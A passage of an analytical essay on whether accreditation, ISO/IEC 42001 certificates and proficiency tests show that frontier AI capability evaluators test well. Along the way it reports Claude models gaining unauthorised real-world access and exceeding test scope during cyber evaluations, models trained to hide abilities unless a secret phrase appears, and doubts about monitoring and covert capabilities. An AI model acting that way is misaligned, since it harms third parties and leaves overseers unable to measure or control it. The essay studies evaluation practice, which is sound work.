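An organiser can deal with that case by hiding an ability in a model. It trains the model to perform badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. It then measures how well the model does with the phrase, which gives it the true value, and sends the model to the evaluators without revealing the phrase. The technique is plausible, since Thurnherr and colleagues cite 2024 research showing that models can be prompted or trained to hide specific capabilities or aim for particular scores.

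Planted abilities are imperfect reference samples. A hidden ability may come back after a little extra training, while a natural one may appear only after days of work on better tools, so evaluators who are good at finding the first might be mediocre at finding the second. For safety, the organiser would probably also plant something harmless, which would test the evaluators' skill at elicitation but not their knowledge of pathogens or networks. I would be cautious about a pass in such a test, but a clear failure would be strong evidence of a problem.

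### Secret tasks

Evaluators keep many of their tasks secret because leaked tasks may end up in a model's training data and some tasks would be dangerous to publish. But an assessor has to see a test to judge it, and a proficiency test works best when every participant runs the same tasks.

Common Criteria laboratories manage a milder version of this problem. ISO/IEC TS 23532-1 requires them to ensure that only the intended recipients can see an evaluation report, and allows them to omit source code or test details from some of their output where necessary. An accreditation schedule can likewise name a type of test without describing any task. A proficiency-test organiser could write new tasks for each round and retire them afterwards, which is expensive but keeps the evaluators' own tasks private.

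Thurnherr and colleagues write that developing evaluations with classified material at scale is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some areas. They also warn against exaggerating the problem, because much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance. A government could supply cleared assessors for the work that does. ILAC already welcomes government representatives who want to take part in laboratory assessments.

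### Accreditations for AI testing by late 2026

No accreditation body is publicly known to have accredited a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 for dangerous capability evaluations. Accreditation for simpler AI tests, such as measuring a classifier's accuracy, is harder to rule out because each country keeps its own directory and the schedules of accredited tests are long. A2LA lists no programme specifically for AI, although its information technology programme might be able to include some AI tests.

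Accreditation of management-system certifiers is much further along. UKAS had seven certification bodies in the first group of its pilot and 12 in the second, and gave its first accreditation in the field to BSI. BSI also sells performance assessments of language models. One reason it gives for choosing this service is that three accreditation bodies have accredited BSI to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation covers auditing management systems, not the assessments.

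The closest case from the traditional system is the NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which ANAB (2026), the American accreditation body, accredited in June 2026 for the safety of physical AI, such as robots and autonomous vehicles. Despite its name, the lab is accredited as an inspection body, under ISO/IEC 17020, and not as a laboratory. It evaluates whether systems that other companies build with NVIDIA's own Halos platform meet recognised safety requirements, which is quite different from finding out what a general-purpose model could do if misused.

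Singapore has gone furthest in recognising testers of AI. The AI Verify Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The Foundation's *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that the firms have demonstrated technical competency in their accredited testing services. Each firm's recognition covers specific competencies and lasts a year.

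AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes a programme for firms that test generative AI applications, such as a company's customer-service chatbot. The foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines, for example a Singaporean government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's finances, operations and commitment to doing business in Singapore. The foundation is separate from the country's national laboratory scheme, which uses ISO/IEC 17025 and is set out in the Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC-SINGLAS 001* (2026). The programme shows that an accreditor can assess AI testing services directly and limit its recognition to the ones it has checked, though accreditation does not make the five firms frontier evaluators.

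CREST, which accredits cybersecurity companies, has introduced requirements for penetration testers who use AI as a tool. It plans to extend the programme to AI-enabled systems.

### Where laboratory accreditation could mislead

A laboratory can perform a method well and still measure the wrong thing. An evaluator might be accredited for a multiple-choice microbiology test, grade it carefully, and produce results that other laboratories can reproduce. If a regulator then takes a low score as proof that the model can't help anyone make a weapon, the accreditation makes a bad inference look credible. Validating the method for its intended use should catch some of these errors, but the evaluator could define that use narrowly, as "measuring knowledge of microbiology", and the method would be valid.

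Statements of uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose that a model fails all 20 runs of a test. If the runs are independent, the evaluator can calculate with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 14%, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 20. The calculation is correct for the tools and time limit used in the test, but it doesn't cover how the model would do with better tools, which is often the larger uncertainty. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to identify what contributes to their uncertainty, but nobody yet has a good way to quantify the effect of elicitation methods that the tester didn't think of.

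Accreditation also cannot make up for access or time that the developer refuses, so an excellent accredited laboratory may produce a less informative report than an unaccredited group that is given more access or time.

Buyers can also misread the scope, which is the most useful part of the credential. An evaluator accredited for cyber tests could sell biological tests too, and a hurried buyer might assume that the accreditation covers both. ILAC advises buyers to check with the laboratory which specific tests it is accredited for. If the scope is flexible, buyers should also ask for the current list of methods and the date an outside assessor last examined the one they are paying for.

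## Whether good management is evidence of good testing

A frontier evaluator cannot yet show a buyer a laboratory accreditation for its dangerous capability tests, but it can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The buyer might treat the certificate as indirect evidence of testing skill, using an argument like this:

1. Many bad test results come from bad process, such as lost records, a test of the wrong model version or a conflict of interest that nobody reported.
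2. A management system reduces such failures.
3. Auditors can tell whether a management system works.
4. A certified evaluator is therefore more likely to test well than an uncertified one.

The premises only have to hold often enough to make certificates more common among good testers than among bad ones.

### Mistakes that better process could prevent

Some serious failures in AI testing have had little to do with skill at elicitation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber evaluations, all built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online.

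Preventing this required someone to check that the environment was isolated before the runs began, which took no insight into language models. A written procedure naming a person responsible for the check might have been enough.

The search for such cases also had a records problem. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It missed another set in which Claude had internet access, and discovered it only while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. That set contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, which turned up no other case as severe. A reliable register of which test environments could reach the internet might have made the search much smaller.

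Another incident at AISI is harder to blame on a departure from procedure. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard. An auditor comparing those runs with the institute's usual practice would have found that the testers followed it. A good risk assessment might have identified the danger beforehand, but only if someone had imagined what the model might do.

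Even the misconfigured tests went wrong for reasons beyond bad process. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security" and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had been less balanced in an earlier letter to Congress, which called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". It later walked the letter back, according to criticisms by Nathan Calvin summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

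Bad process does cause real failures, but the argument also depends on what share of bad results it causes, and nobody has published a count for frontier evaluations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of an evaluator's 100 reports are seriously wrong, 10 because of process errors and 30 because of weak elicitation. A management system that halves the process errors would prevent 5 wrong reports and leave 35. If process errors caused 30 of the 40 instead, the same system would prevent 15 and leave 25.

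The share of errors that come from poor management probably depends on the kind of test. A skilled tester can add less to a multiple-choice test, so mixed-up files or the wrong model version may cause a larger share of the errors. In a long test on a cyber range, the choice of tools and the time limit can determine the result, and an evaluator could choose either badly while keeping perfect records.

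### What certification did in other industries

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term studies of its effects, but researchers have studied older management-system standards. Certified firms might do better because the standard improved them (a certification effect) or because they were better to begin with (selection). A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms cannot separate these two explanations.

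Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

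Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe. An ambitious manager might both seek a certificate and expand the business, so the company would grow faster even if the certificate had no effect.

Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch studied the finances of publicly traded American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. They compared firms that obtained ISO 9000 certification with uncertified firms in the same industry that had been of similar size or profitability. The certified firms' financial performance improved relative to that of the uncertified firms. The size and timing of the improvement varied with the comparison group, but three years after certification it was statistically significant for all of them.

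Higher profits are weak evidence of better products, though. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can raise sales without any change in the factory.

Studies of environmental and safety standards measure outcomes closer to the standards' purpose. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The difference remained after they controlled for past emissions and compliance and tried to account for the facilities' choice to seek certification.

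Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) looked for selection and effect separately in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* They combined certification companies' data with American injury records to study OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses, and certification reduced the number further.

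Together these studies are decent evidence that management systems reduce failures. They also give reason to expect the largest improvements in the area a standard covers. Certification to a safety standard reduced injuries, whereas certification to a quality standard was followed by only a slight fall in injury rates. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Still, ISO/IEC 42001 is about governing AI responsibly, and more accurate capability tests would be at most a side benefit.

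Another reason for caution is that a management system can only help an organisation correct the errors it finds out about. A factory learns of defects when customers return the goods, and an injured worker is hard to overlook. But an evaluator that underestimates a model may not find out, because the developer has little reason to complain about a reassuringly low score and outsiders don't know what the right score would have been.

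A closer comparison would give certified and uncertified evaluators the same model to test, ideally one with a hidden ability planted by the organiser, and see who found more of it. No such study of frontier evaluators appears to exist. It would need many more evaluators than the field now has, because with only three or four in each group, one unusually good team could decide the result.

The better performance of certified firms could come from the management system improving their work, or from careful firms being more likely to seek certification. A buyer choosing between two evaluators can benefit in either case, because the certificate helps identify the better one. A regulator that makes certification compulsory loses most of the certificate's value as a sign of care, because careless evaluators will then get certified too, and is left with only the improvement the management system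 itself produces.

### Two evaluators with the same procedures

Auditors can partly tell whether a management system works. They can find missing records and ignored procedures, as in the earlier example of the AI grader that went into use after failing its check. But companies with the same certificate can differ a lot in how seriously they apply the standard, and an outsider can't see the difference from the certificate alone. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly.

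The difficulty remains for capability tests even if everyone applies the standard conscientiously. Imagine two evaluators, Alder and Birch, that copied their management system from the same template. Their procedure for cyber tests gives testers 40 hours to develop prompts and tools on a practice set. The testers must log every change and have a colleague review the setup before they run the model 20 times on the real tasks.

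Both evaluators test the same model. Alder's testers notice that it forgets the results of its early network scans, so they give it a place to store notes, and it succeeds in 14 of 20 runs. Birch's testers see it repeating the same steps, conclude that it is confused about the goal, and spend their 40 hours rewording the instructions. It succeeds in 3 of 20 runs. Both teams log 12 changes, complete the review on time and report their scores accurately.

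An auditor who visits Birch sees a complete log, a signed review and a report that matches the raw results. The testers have the training Birch requires. A score as low as 3 out of 20 would be accurate for many models, and nothing in the file shows that this one could have done much better. The auditor would have the same grounds for a good finding at Birch as at Alder.

If the same certification body audited Alder and Birch, an auditor might notice that the two evaluators' results for one model were far apart. The auditor would have good reason to ask questions, but the duty of confidentiality would normally prevent them from telling Birch what Alder had found. The gap also would not show which evaluator was right, because the model might have succeeded in Alder's test due to a password someone left in a file.

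An experienced evaluator who read Birch's log would see 12 changes to the wording and none to the tools, and would recognize this as a bad sign. The records look identical only to someone without that expertise, which is the best reason to put such an evaluator on the audit team. But the evaluator would be judging elicitation, and the certificate would give a buyer evidence of Birch's testing skill only because the audit had gone beyond what the standards require.

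A defender of management systems could also say that Birch's system was incomplete. If its procedure had required testers to retest old models with newer tools, or to exchange results with another evaluator, Birch would eventually have discovered that its scores were too low. Auditors could then have followed up under the standard's requirements on evaluation and improvement, for example by asking what Birch did after it learned of the gap. A certificate is therefore better evidence when the holder has chosen to include a check on the accuracy of its results in its system.

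Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, not only validate the approach the company has already chosen. If auditors of evaluators had the same freedom, one could ask Birch to run the model again with a note-taking tool. The rerun would take a few hours, and the auditor would probably learn more about Birch's skill from it than from several days of reading Birch's records.

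### How far a certificate should change a buyer's mind

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. For a competent evaluator (C), an incompetent one (I) and a passed audit, the rule is:

P(C given pass) = P(pass given C) × P(C) / [P(pass given C) × P(C) + P(pass given I) × P(I)]

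The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that an evaluator is competent at cyber tests. If 90% of competent and 70% of incompetent evaluators pass a management-system audit, a pass raises that probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. If 90% of competent and 20% of incompetent evaluators pass a proficiency test, a pass raises it from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%.

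| Assessment | Competent evaluators that pass | Incompetent evaluators that pass | Probability of competence after a pass | Probability of competence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system audit | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Proficiency test | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

Competent evaluators do equally well on a management-system audit and a proficiency test. The proficiency test is better evidence of competence only because most incompetent evaluators fail it. A buyer judging a credential should therefore ask how many incompetent evaluators could get it. Sellers are less likely to advertise that number than the number of competent evaluators who have it.

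With these figures, a failed audit is more informative than a passed one, because a failure lowers the probability that the evaluator is competent from 50% to 25%, while a pass raises it by only six points. But buyers rarely hear of failures, because an evaluator can usually correct its failings and then receive the certificate. If this raises the eventual pass rates to 98% for competent evaluators and 95% for incompetent ones, a certificate raises the probability from 50% to 51%.

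A certificate adds little once the buyer has better evidence. The probability that an evaluator is competent is 82% if it has passed only the proficiency test and about 85% if it also holds a certificate, assuming the two results are independent among evaluators of equal competence.

The 70% pass rate for incompetent evaluators is debatable and should vary by certificate. If the certificate's scope covers the evaluations and the audit team included someone who had run similar ones, perhaps only 40% of incompetent evaluators would pass, and a pass would raise the probability that an evaluator is competent to 69%. If the scope covers only an office chatbot, competent and incompetent evaluators should pass equally often, and a pass should leave the buyer's estimate at 50%.

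These calculations treat passing the audit as the evidence, but a buyer sees whether the evaluator holds a certificate, which also depends on who applies. Small research groups with excellent testers may not apply. Suppose 30% of competent evaluators and 50% of incompetent ones apply, and they pass at the original rates of 90% and 70%. Of all competent evaluators, 27% would hold a certificate, compared with 35% of incompetent ones. A certificate would then lower the probability of competence from 50% to about 44%, even though competent applicants are more likely to pass the audit.

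If the application rates were reversed, a certificate would raise the probability to 68%. Viswanathan and her colleagues found this kind of favourable selection in occupational safety, but AI evaluation may be different. A workplace with few injuries can show an auditor its safety record, whereas skill at elicitation does little to prepare an evaluator for an audit. Large firms may apply more often simply because they already hold other ISO certificates and have staff who know the process.

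### METR's review of a certified company

Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which seems to cover its commercial products. It also regularly publishes a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of that report. Anthropic is a developer rather than an outside evaluator, but it tests its own models, so its case shows how a certifier's verdict on management compares with METR's verdict on technical evidence.

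In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring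 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. METR did not test the models for this review, so the review is evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument rather than a second measurement.

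The certificate and the review can both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. An auditor of the management system would check whether the company has a process for assessing risk, whether the responsible staff followed it and whether they documented the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would be good evidence on all three. Its section on misalignment defines its terms, divides the argument into eight claims, describes a review process that takes place before internal deployment and lists limitations. METR asked whether the evidence was strong enough to support the conclusion. A company can complete every step of its risk assessment and still lack strong enough evidence.

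The first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges among the limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. An auditor could properly count this as a sign of good practice because the company has identified and recorded a weakness, but it is also a reason for doubt for anyone who needs to know what the models can do.

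The certificate and the review come closest to conflicting on monitoring. If the certificate's scope includes Anthropic's internal use of new models, the auditors may have confirmed that the monitoring exists and that staff respond to its alerts. This would be compatible with METR's view that the monitoring is weaker than it appears. The certificate and the review would contradict each other only on a more specific finding, for example if the auditors had accepted evidence that the monitoring caught 95% of planted misbehaviour and METR had found that it caught half. Neither Anthropic's announcement of the certificate nor the certification rules require anyone to publish such a figure.

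METR's reviews of another section of the report, on the risk that models automate research and development, are more varied. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

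Anthropic was certified both when METR found its argument inadequate and when METR largely agreed with it, so the certificate would not have helped a reader guess either verdict. Because the certificate was about equally likely in both cases, Bayes' rule implies that it should hardly change anyone's belief about the quality of the argument.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* does disclose the sort of failure that a management system is supposed to catch. A classifier had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier, and the company retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap probably occurred while the company held its certificate, which dates from January 2025. Certified companies, then, can still have ordinary process failures, including long ones. A single lapse doesn't show that the management system was useless,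 since the company might have had more lapses without it, and the classifier may have been outside its scope.

Good test results cannot replace evidence about management either. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction errors" to mean wrong conclusions that come from treating part of a system as the whole, such as judging a company's overall risk from tests of one model. METR agreed with Anthropic about misalignment mainly because of what the models could not yet do. As the models improve, that support will weaken, and Anthropic's case will depend more on its safeguards and monitoring, which need good management to work.

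## How an accurate certificate can create false assurance

False assurance is confidence that a relying party draws from a credential that doesn't support it. This can happen even when the credential is genuine and every statement on it is true. Suppose Birch, the evaluator from the previous section whose weak tools led it to underestimate a model, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering its cyber evaluations. An insurer sees the certificate, concludes that Birch's low score for the model is reliable, and offers the model's developer cheap cover for damage from cyberattacks. The certificate is accurate, but it states only that Birch's management system meets the standard.

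The inference would be mistaken even if its conclusion were true. An insurer that reasoned the same way about Alder, the more skilled evaluator, would have trusted a good score, but its reasoning would still have been faulty.

Certificates can also mislead in other ways, which need different remedies.

| Problem | What might happen at Birch | Is the certificate accurate? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
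| Fraud | Birch forges the reviews that its procedure requires | No | Forensic checks and penalties |
| Auditor error | The auditor overlooks a serious failing in the records | No | Better training, or a second auditor |
| Lenient auditing | The auditor sees the failing but plays it down to keep the client | Probably not | Changing who chooses and pays the auditor |
| False assurance | Birch follows its procedures, the auditor confirms this, and the insurer takes it as proof that the scores are right | Yes | Better information for the insurer, or a check on the tests themselves |

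Much of the writing on audits is about lenient auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from audits in other fields, finds clear precedent for auditors being compromised because the organisation they audit selects, pays or employs them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Both measures seem sensible, but a perfectly independent auditor would have issued Birch the same certificate.

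Outsiders often find it hard to tell which problem has occurred. South Korea's national certificate for information security and privacy management, ISMS-P, is modelled on ISO/IEC 27001, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* reports that by December 2025, 27 of the 263 certified companies had suffered data breaches and none had lost its certificate. Leniency could explain this, but a company can also suffer a breach while meeting the standard, and a breach in a part of the business that the certificate never covered may not justify withdrawing it.

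### Auditing the system of control

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why people infer too much from audits. In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could not easily judge the quality of teaching or surgery, so they examined each organisation's own system for controlling quality. Power called this the control of control. Auditors can do it well without examining the work itself, but the public assumes that someone has examined the work.

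According to Power, such audits can also lead staff to keep one set of records to satisfy auditors and otherwise carry on as before, or to change their work to suit the audit. At Birch, testers with a free afternoon might complete the log of prompt changes instead of building a better tool for the model, because an auditor would notice a gap in the log but not the missing tool.

Power's theory is an interpretation of how institutions behave, not a measurement of how often audits fail. A strong version, that audits of systems are only a ritual, is hard to reconcile with the studies of air pollution and workplace injuries in the previous section, where certified sites performed better. But those researchers could count emissions and injuries, and nobody has a comparable count of how often evaluators underestimate models. Audits of an evaluator's system could therefore stop reflecting the quality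 of its tests for years without anyone noticing.

### Reading a certificate for the organisation as one for its tests

The insurer in the Birch example took a finding about an organisation and applied it to a particular piece of work. Kavanagh (2026), in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line*, warns against doing this with AI products. Kavanagh, who led AI governance at AWS and Microsoft, considers certification a real achievement but writes that it reveals "almost nothing about whether any specific AI system is actually behaving safely". He sells training in AI governance, so he benefits if companies believe that certification is only the start, but his point follows from the way the audit works.

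Some people apparently also read the certificate as evidence about individuals, since the AIQI Consortium corrects that mistake at the start of its FAQ.

A data breach in Canadian schools shows how confidence in a company's general security arrangements can hide a specific weakness. In December 2024, an attacker used stolen credentials to enter PowerSource, a support portal run by the education software company PowerSchool, and used it to reach school records. PowerSchool's recent data agreements promised customers information about its ISO/IEC 27001 certification and its SOC 2 reports, which are auditors' reports on a company's controls. Alberta's privacy commissioner found in *Investigation Report Regarding PowerSchool Breach* (Alberta OIPC, 2025) that most of the 33 school bodies involved had treated the security terms in their agreements as sufficient to meet their legal duty.

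The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, in which users confirm a login with something besides a password. Ontario IPC, the privacy regulator in another affected province, called this a contributing factor. PowerSchool's policy required multi-factor authentication "for any system which supports MFA", but the company said it had not originally designed the portal to support it. The policy as worded may therefore not have applied to the portal.

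An auditor applying the relevant control in ISO/IEC 27001 might not have caught this. As Alberta OIPC summarises it, the control requires secure authentication based on the organisation's restrictions on access to information and its access policy. An auditor could have found that the login complied with that policy, much as Birch's auditor would find that its testers had followed their procedure. The auditor might still have objected that a password was too weak for a portal with access to children's records.

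This case is an imperfect example of false assurance from a certificate, because broken promises may explain part of the failure. The certificate was one item in a long list of promises, and the Alberta commissioner found flaws in PowerSchool's security when she compared it with the agreements. She considered it reasonable for the schools to rely on terms that looked adequate on paper, but held that they remained accountable and that their policies should have provided for evaluating the vendor's security and auditing it periodically.

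### Overlooking a narrow scope

A relying party can understand what kind of certificate it is looking at and still miss how little of the organisation the certificate covers. This mistake is easier to correct because the certificate's scope states what is covered, but the reader has to check it.

The Korean telecom company KT had an ISMS-P certificate that covered only some of its IT services. Hackers copied the authentication credentials of femtocells, small base stations KT installs on customers' premises to improve the signal, and connected their own devices to its telecom network. They had access for nearly a year. The Korean privacy regulator, PIPC (2026), found that the attack exposed the data of 16,647 subscribers and that 368 of them suffered fraudulent payments. It fined KT about 54 billion won and recommended extending the certificate to the telecom network.

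A customer who knew only that KT was certified could easily have assumed that the certificate covered the network carrying their calls. PIPC does not report that anyone relied on the certificate in this way, so the case shows only that its scope was narrow.

SK Telecom, another Korean carrier, had the same gap as KT. After a breach at SK Telecom affected more than 23 million users, the regulator told the company to obtain ISMS-P certification for the affected networks, as MLex (2025) reported.

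The Korean government has since announced reforms that address the problem of scope. According to Digital Today's *South Korea overhauls ISMS, ISMS-P certification, adds enhanced tier*, it will widen certificates in phases until they fully include the equipment and facilities behind a certified service, and will require them to include assets connected to the internet. It will also make certification compulsory for mobile carriers and apply stricter audit methods to the services that most affect people's lives. A similar rule for AI evaluators might require any certificate that mentions AI evaluation to cover every kind of capability test the evaluator sells. This would prevent an evaluator from certifying only its office chatbot or grading software and letting clients assume that the certificate covers its other work, although the audit would still examine how the evaluator manages its tests,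 not whether they are accurate.

A certificate's scope is also limited in time. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate audit conclusion about a frontier AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. That may be reasonable for a conflict-of-interest procedure, but a buyer who treats a two-year-old certificate as support for last week's cyber test is applying it to tools and tasks its auditors may never have seen.

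### Passing trust down the chain

Suppose a developer announces that an evaluator certified by a UKAS-accredited certification body has found no dangerous cyber capability in its new model. UKAS judged the certification body competent to audit AI management systems. The certification body correctly found that the evaluator's management system met the standard. The evaluator ran its test and reported the score honestly. But nobody outside the evaluator judged whether the test could detect the capability.

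The certification body never vouched for the test, so even if UKAS and the certification body were 100% reliable, that would not show that the evaluator's score was right. The announcement therefore does not describe a chain of three judgements in which each vouches for the next. In such a chain, if each judgement were 90% reliable and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

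Under ISO/IEC 17025, the accreditation body assesses the laboratory's competence at the tests within its scope, so its accreditation can give readers more reason to trust the test results than management-system certification does. The two arrangements look alike in a press release, though, because both start with a national accreditation body and end with a test report. A busy reader will probably remember the most authoritative name, which is that of the accreditation body, even though in management-system certification that body is the furthest removed from the test.

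People can keep drawing this inference after the evaluator releases the report. An insurer might rely on the developer's summary of the test, and the insurer's customers might take its willingness to offer cover as a sign that the model is safe. By then, the insurer and its customers may not have seen either the certificate or the report.

### Letting the cheaper credential displace the costlier check

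Besides leading to the mistaken beliefs described above, a credential can change what a relying party does. Suppose a regulator used to require every evaluator to repeat two of its past tests in front of a specialist, which took 15 days of expert time. The regulator then accepts an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, which a small evaluator can get with a 6-day audit.

The regulator may be worse off even though the certificate has some value as evidence. Using the previous section's invented figures, a regulator that replaced a proficiency test with a management-system audit would be 56% confident in an evaluator that passed, instead of 82%. Evaluators would also have less reason to pay for repeat tests, since they would have to charge more than competitors whose certificates look just as good to clients.

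Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about AI auditing as a whole in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, arguing that current approaches can be "actively harmful" and that industry-led standards and audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) offers a commercial explanation, describing a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standardisation, share prices and venture capital. Firms that already sell management-system audits would gain if buyers accepted those audits as evidence of technical skill, and they have the staff and clients to spread the practice quickly.

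Researchers often call such dangers "audit-washing". In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, could falsely assure people that a company complies with laws and norms. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people connected with algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten industry leaders. The researchers recommended independent audits against clearly defined standards, disclosure of key findings, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly through accreditation. The AI Now Institute cites their work in describing how policy has created a fast-growing AI audit industry.

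ISO/IEC 42001 certification already meets several of these demands. The standard is published, accredited certifiers are third parties, and accreditation bodies assess them. Certification does much worse on disclosure, because neither the audit report nor the statement of applicability has to be public. But the insurer would have misread Birch's certificate however clear the standard was, because the standard is about something other than testing. False assurance can also arise when everyone is honest, whereas "audit-washing" suggests that somebody is using an audit to deflect criticism.

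Nobody appears to have documented this kind of displacement among frontier evaluators yet. But the conditions for it exist, since six developers have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, and a client can confirm a firm's certificate much faster than it can judge the firm's past tests.

### What a buyer can find out about an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Companies could seek certification from December 2023, but ISO/IEC 42006, the specific rules for their certifiers, did not appear until July 2025. Accreditation bodies could accredit certifiers before then. ANAB accredited Schellman in September 2024 and the Dutch accreditation body accredited BSI that December, according to a timeline in Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). Without the final standard, accreditation bodies had to work from the general rules for certifiers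 and any AI-specific criteria they chose to add, such as the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 that Canada used.

A three-year certificate issued in early 2025 can still be valid in late 2026, but its initial audit may not have met the current standard's rules on auditors' training and experience. A reader who assumes that it did would be drawing false assurance from the certificate. These older certificates are not necessarily worse, since an experienced certifier may have applied stricter criteria than the current standard requires. Readers can check by comparing the certificate's issue date with the date the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and by asking which rules the accreditation body used.

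The registers may not help much. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells checks on suppliers' AI assurance claims, downloaded more than 9,000 records from UKAS's public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. BSI had announced its UKAS accreditation for the standard nine months earlier. The search covered machine-readable records, so a person who opened BSI's schedule might have found the accreditation. The consultancy's program could not read ANAB's directory, and its researchers did not obtain the Dutch register, so the finding applies only to the United Kingdom.

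Tesseract Academy also reports that IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, does not let users list certificates by certification body. This does not establish its conclusion that buyers cannot look up a supplier. The restriction prevents researchers from counting certificates or studying one certifier's clients, but a buyer with the certificate number can still try to verify that certificate or ask the certification body. Confirming that a supplier has no certificate is harder, because a failed search may only mean that the database is incomplete.

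A buyer that obtains the statement of applicability may still struggle to interpret it without purchasing the standard. NIST publishes a free document that maps its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001, but Tesseract Academy counted 281 references in it and found that none pointed to the controls in Annex A, which the statement of applicability lists. Most pointed to the implementation guidance in Annex B. The numbering of the two annexes corresponds, so a reader can usually connect them with some effort.

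BSI cites its management-system accreditations when selling its language-model assessments, so a customer could easily assume that an accreditation body had examined those assessments.

### When certificates do not mislead

Certificates state their limits, including their scope and the disclaimer about product labels. These limits protect a relying party that sees the certificate and knows the vocabulary, but they do little for someone who sees only a logo or an announcement that omits the scope, as Anthropic's did. Certificate holders could fix much of this by quoting the full scope wherever they mention the certificate.

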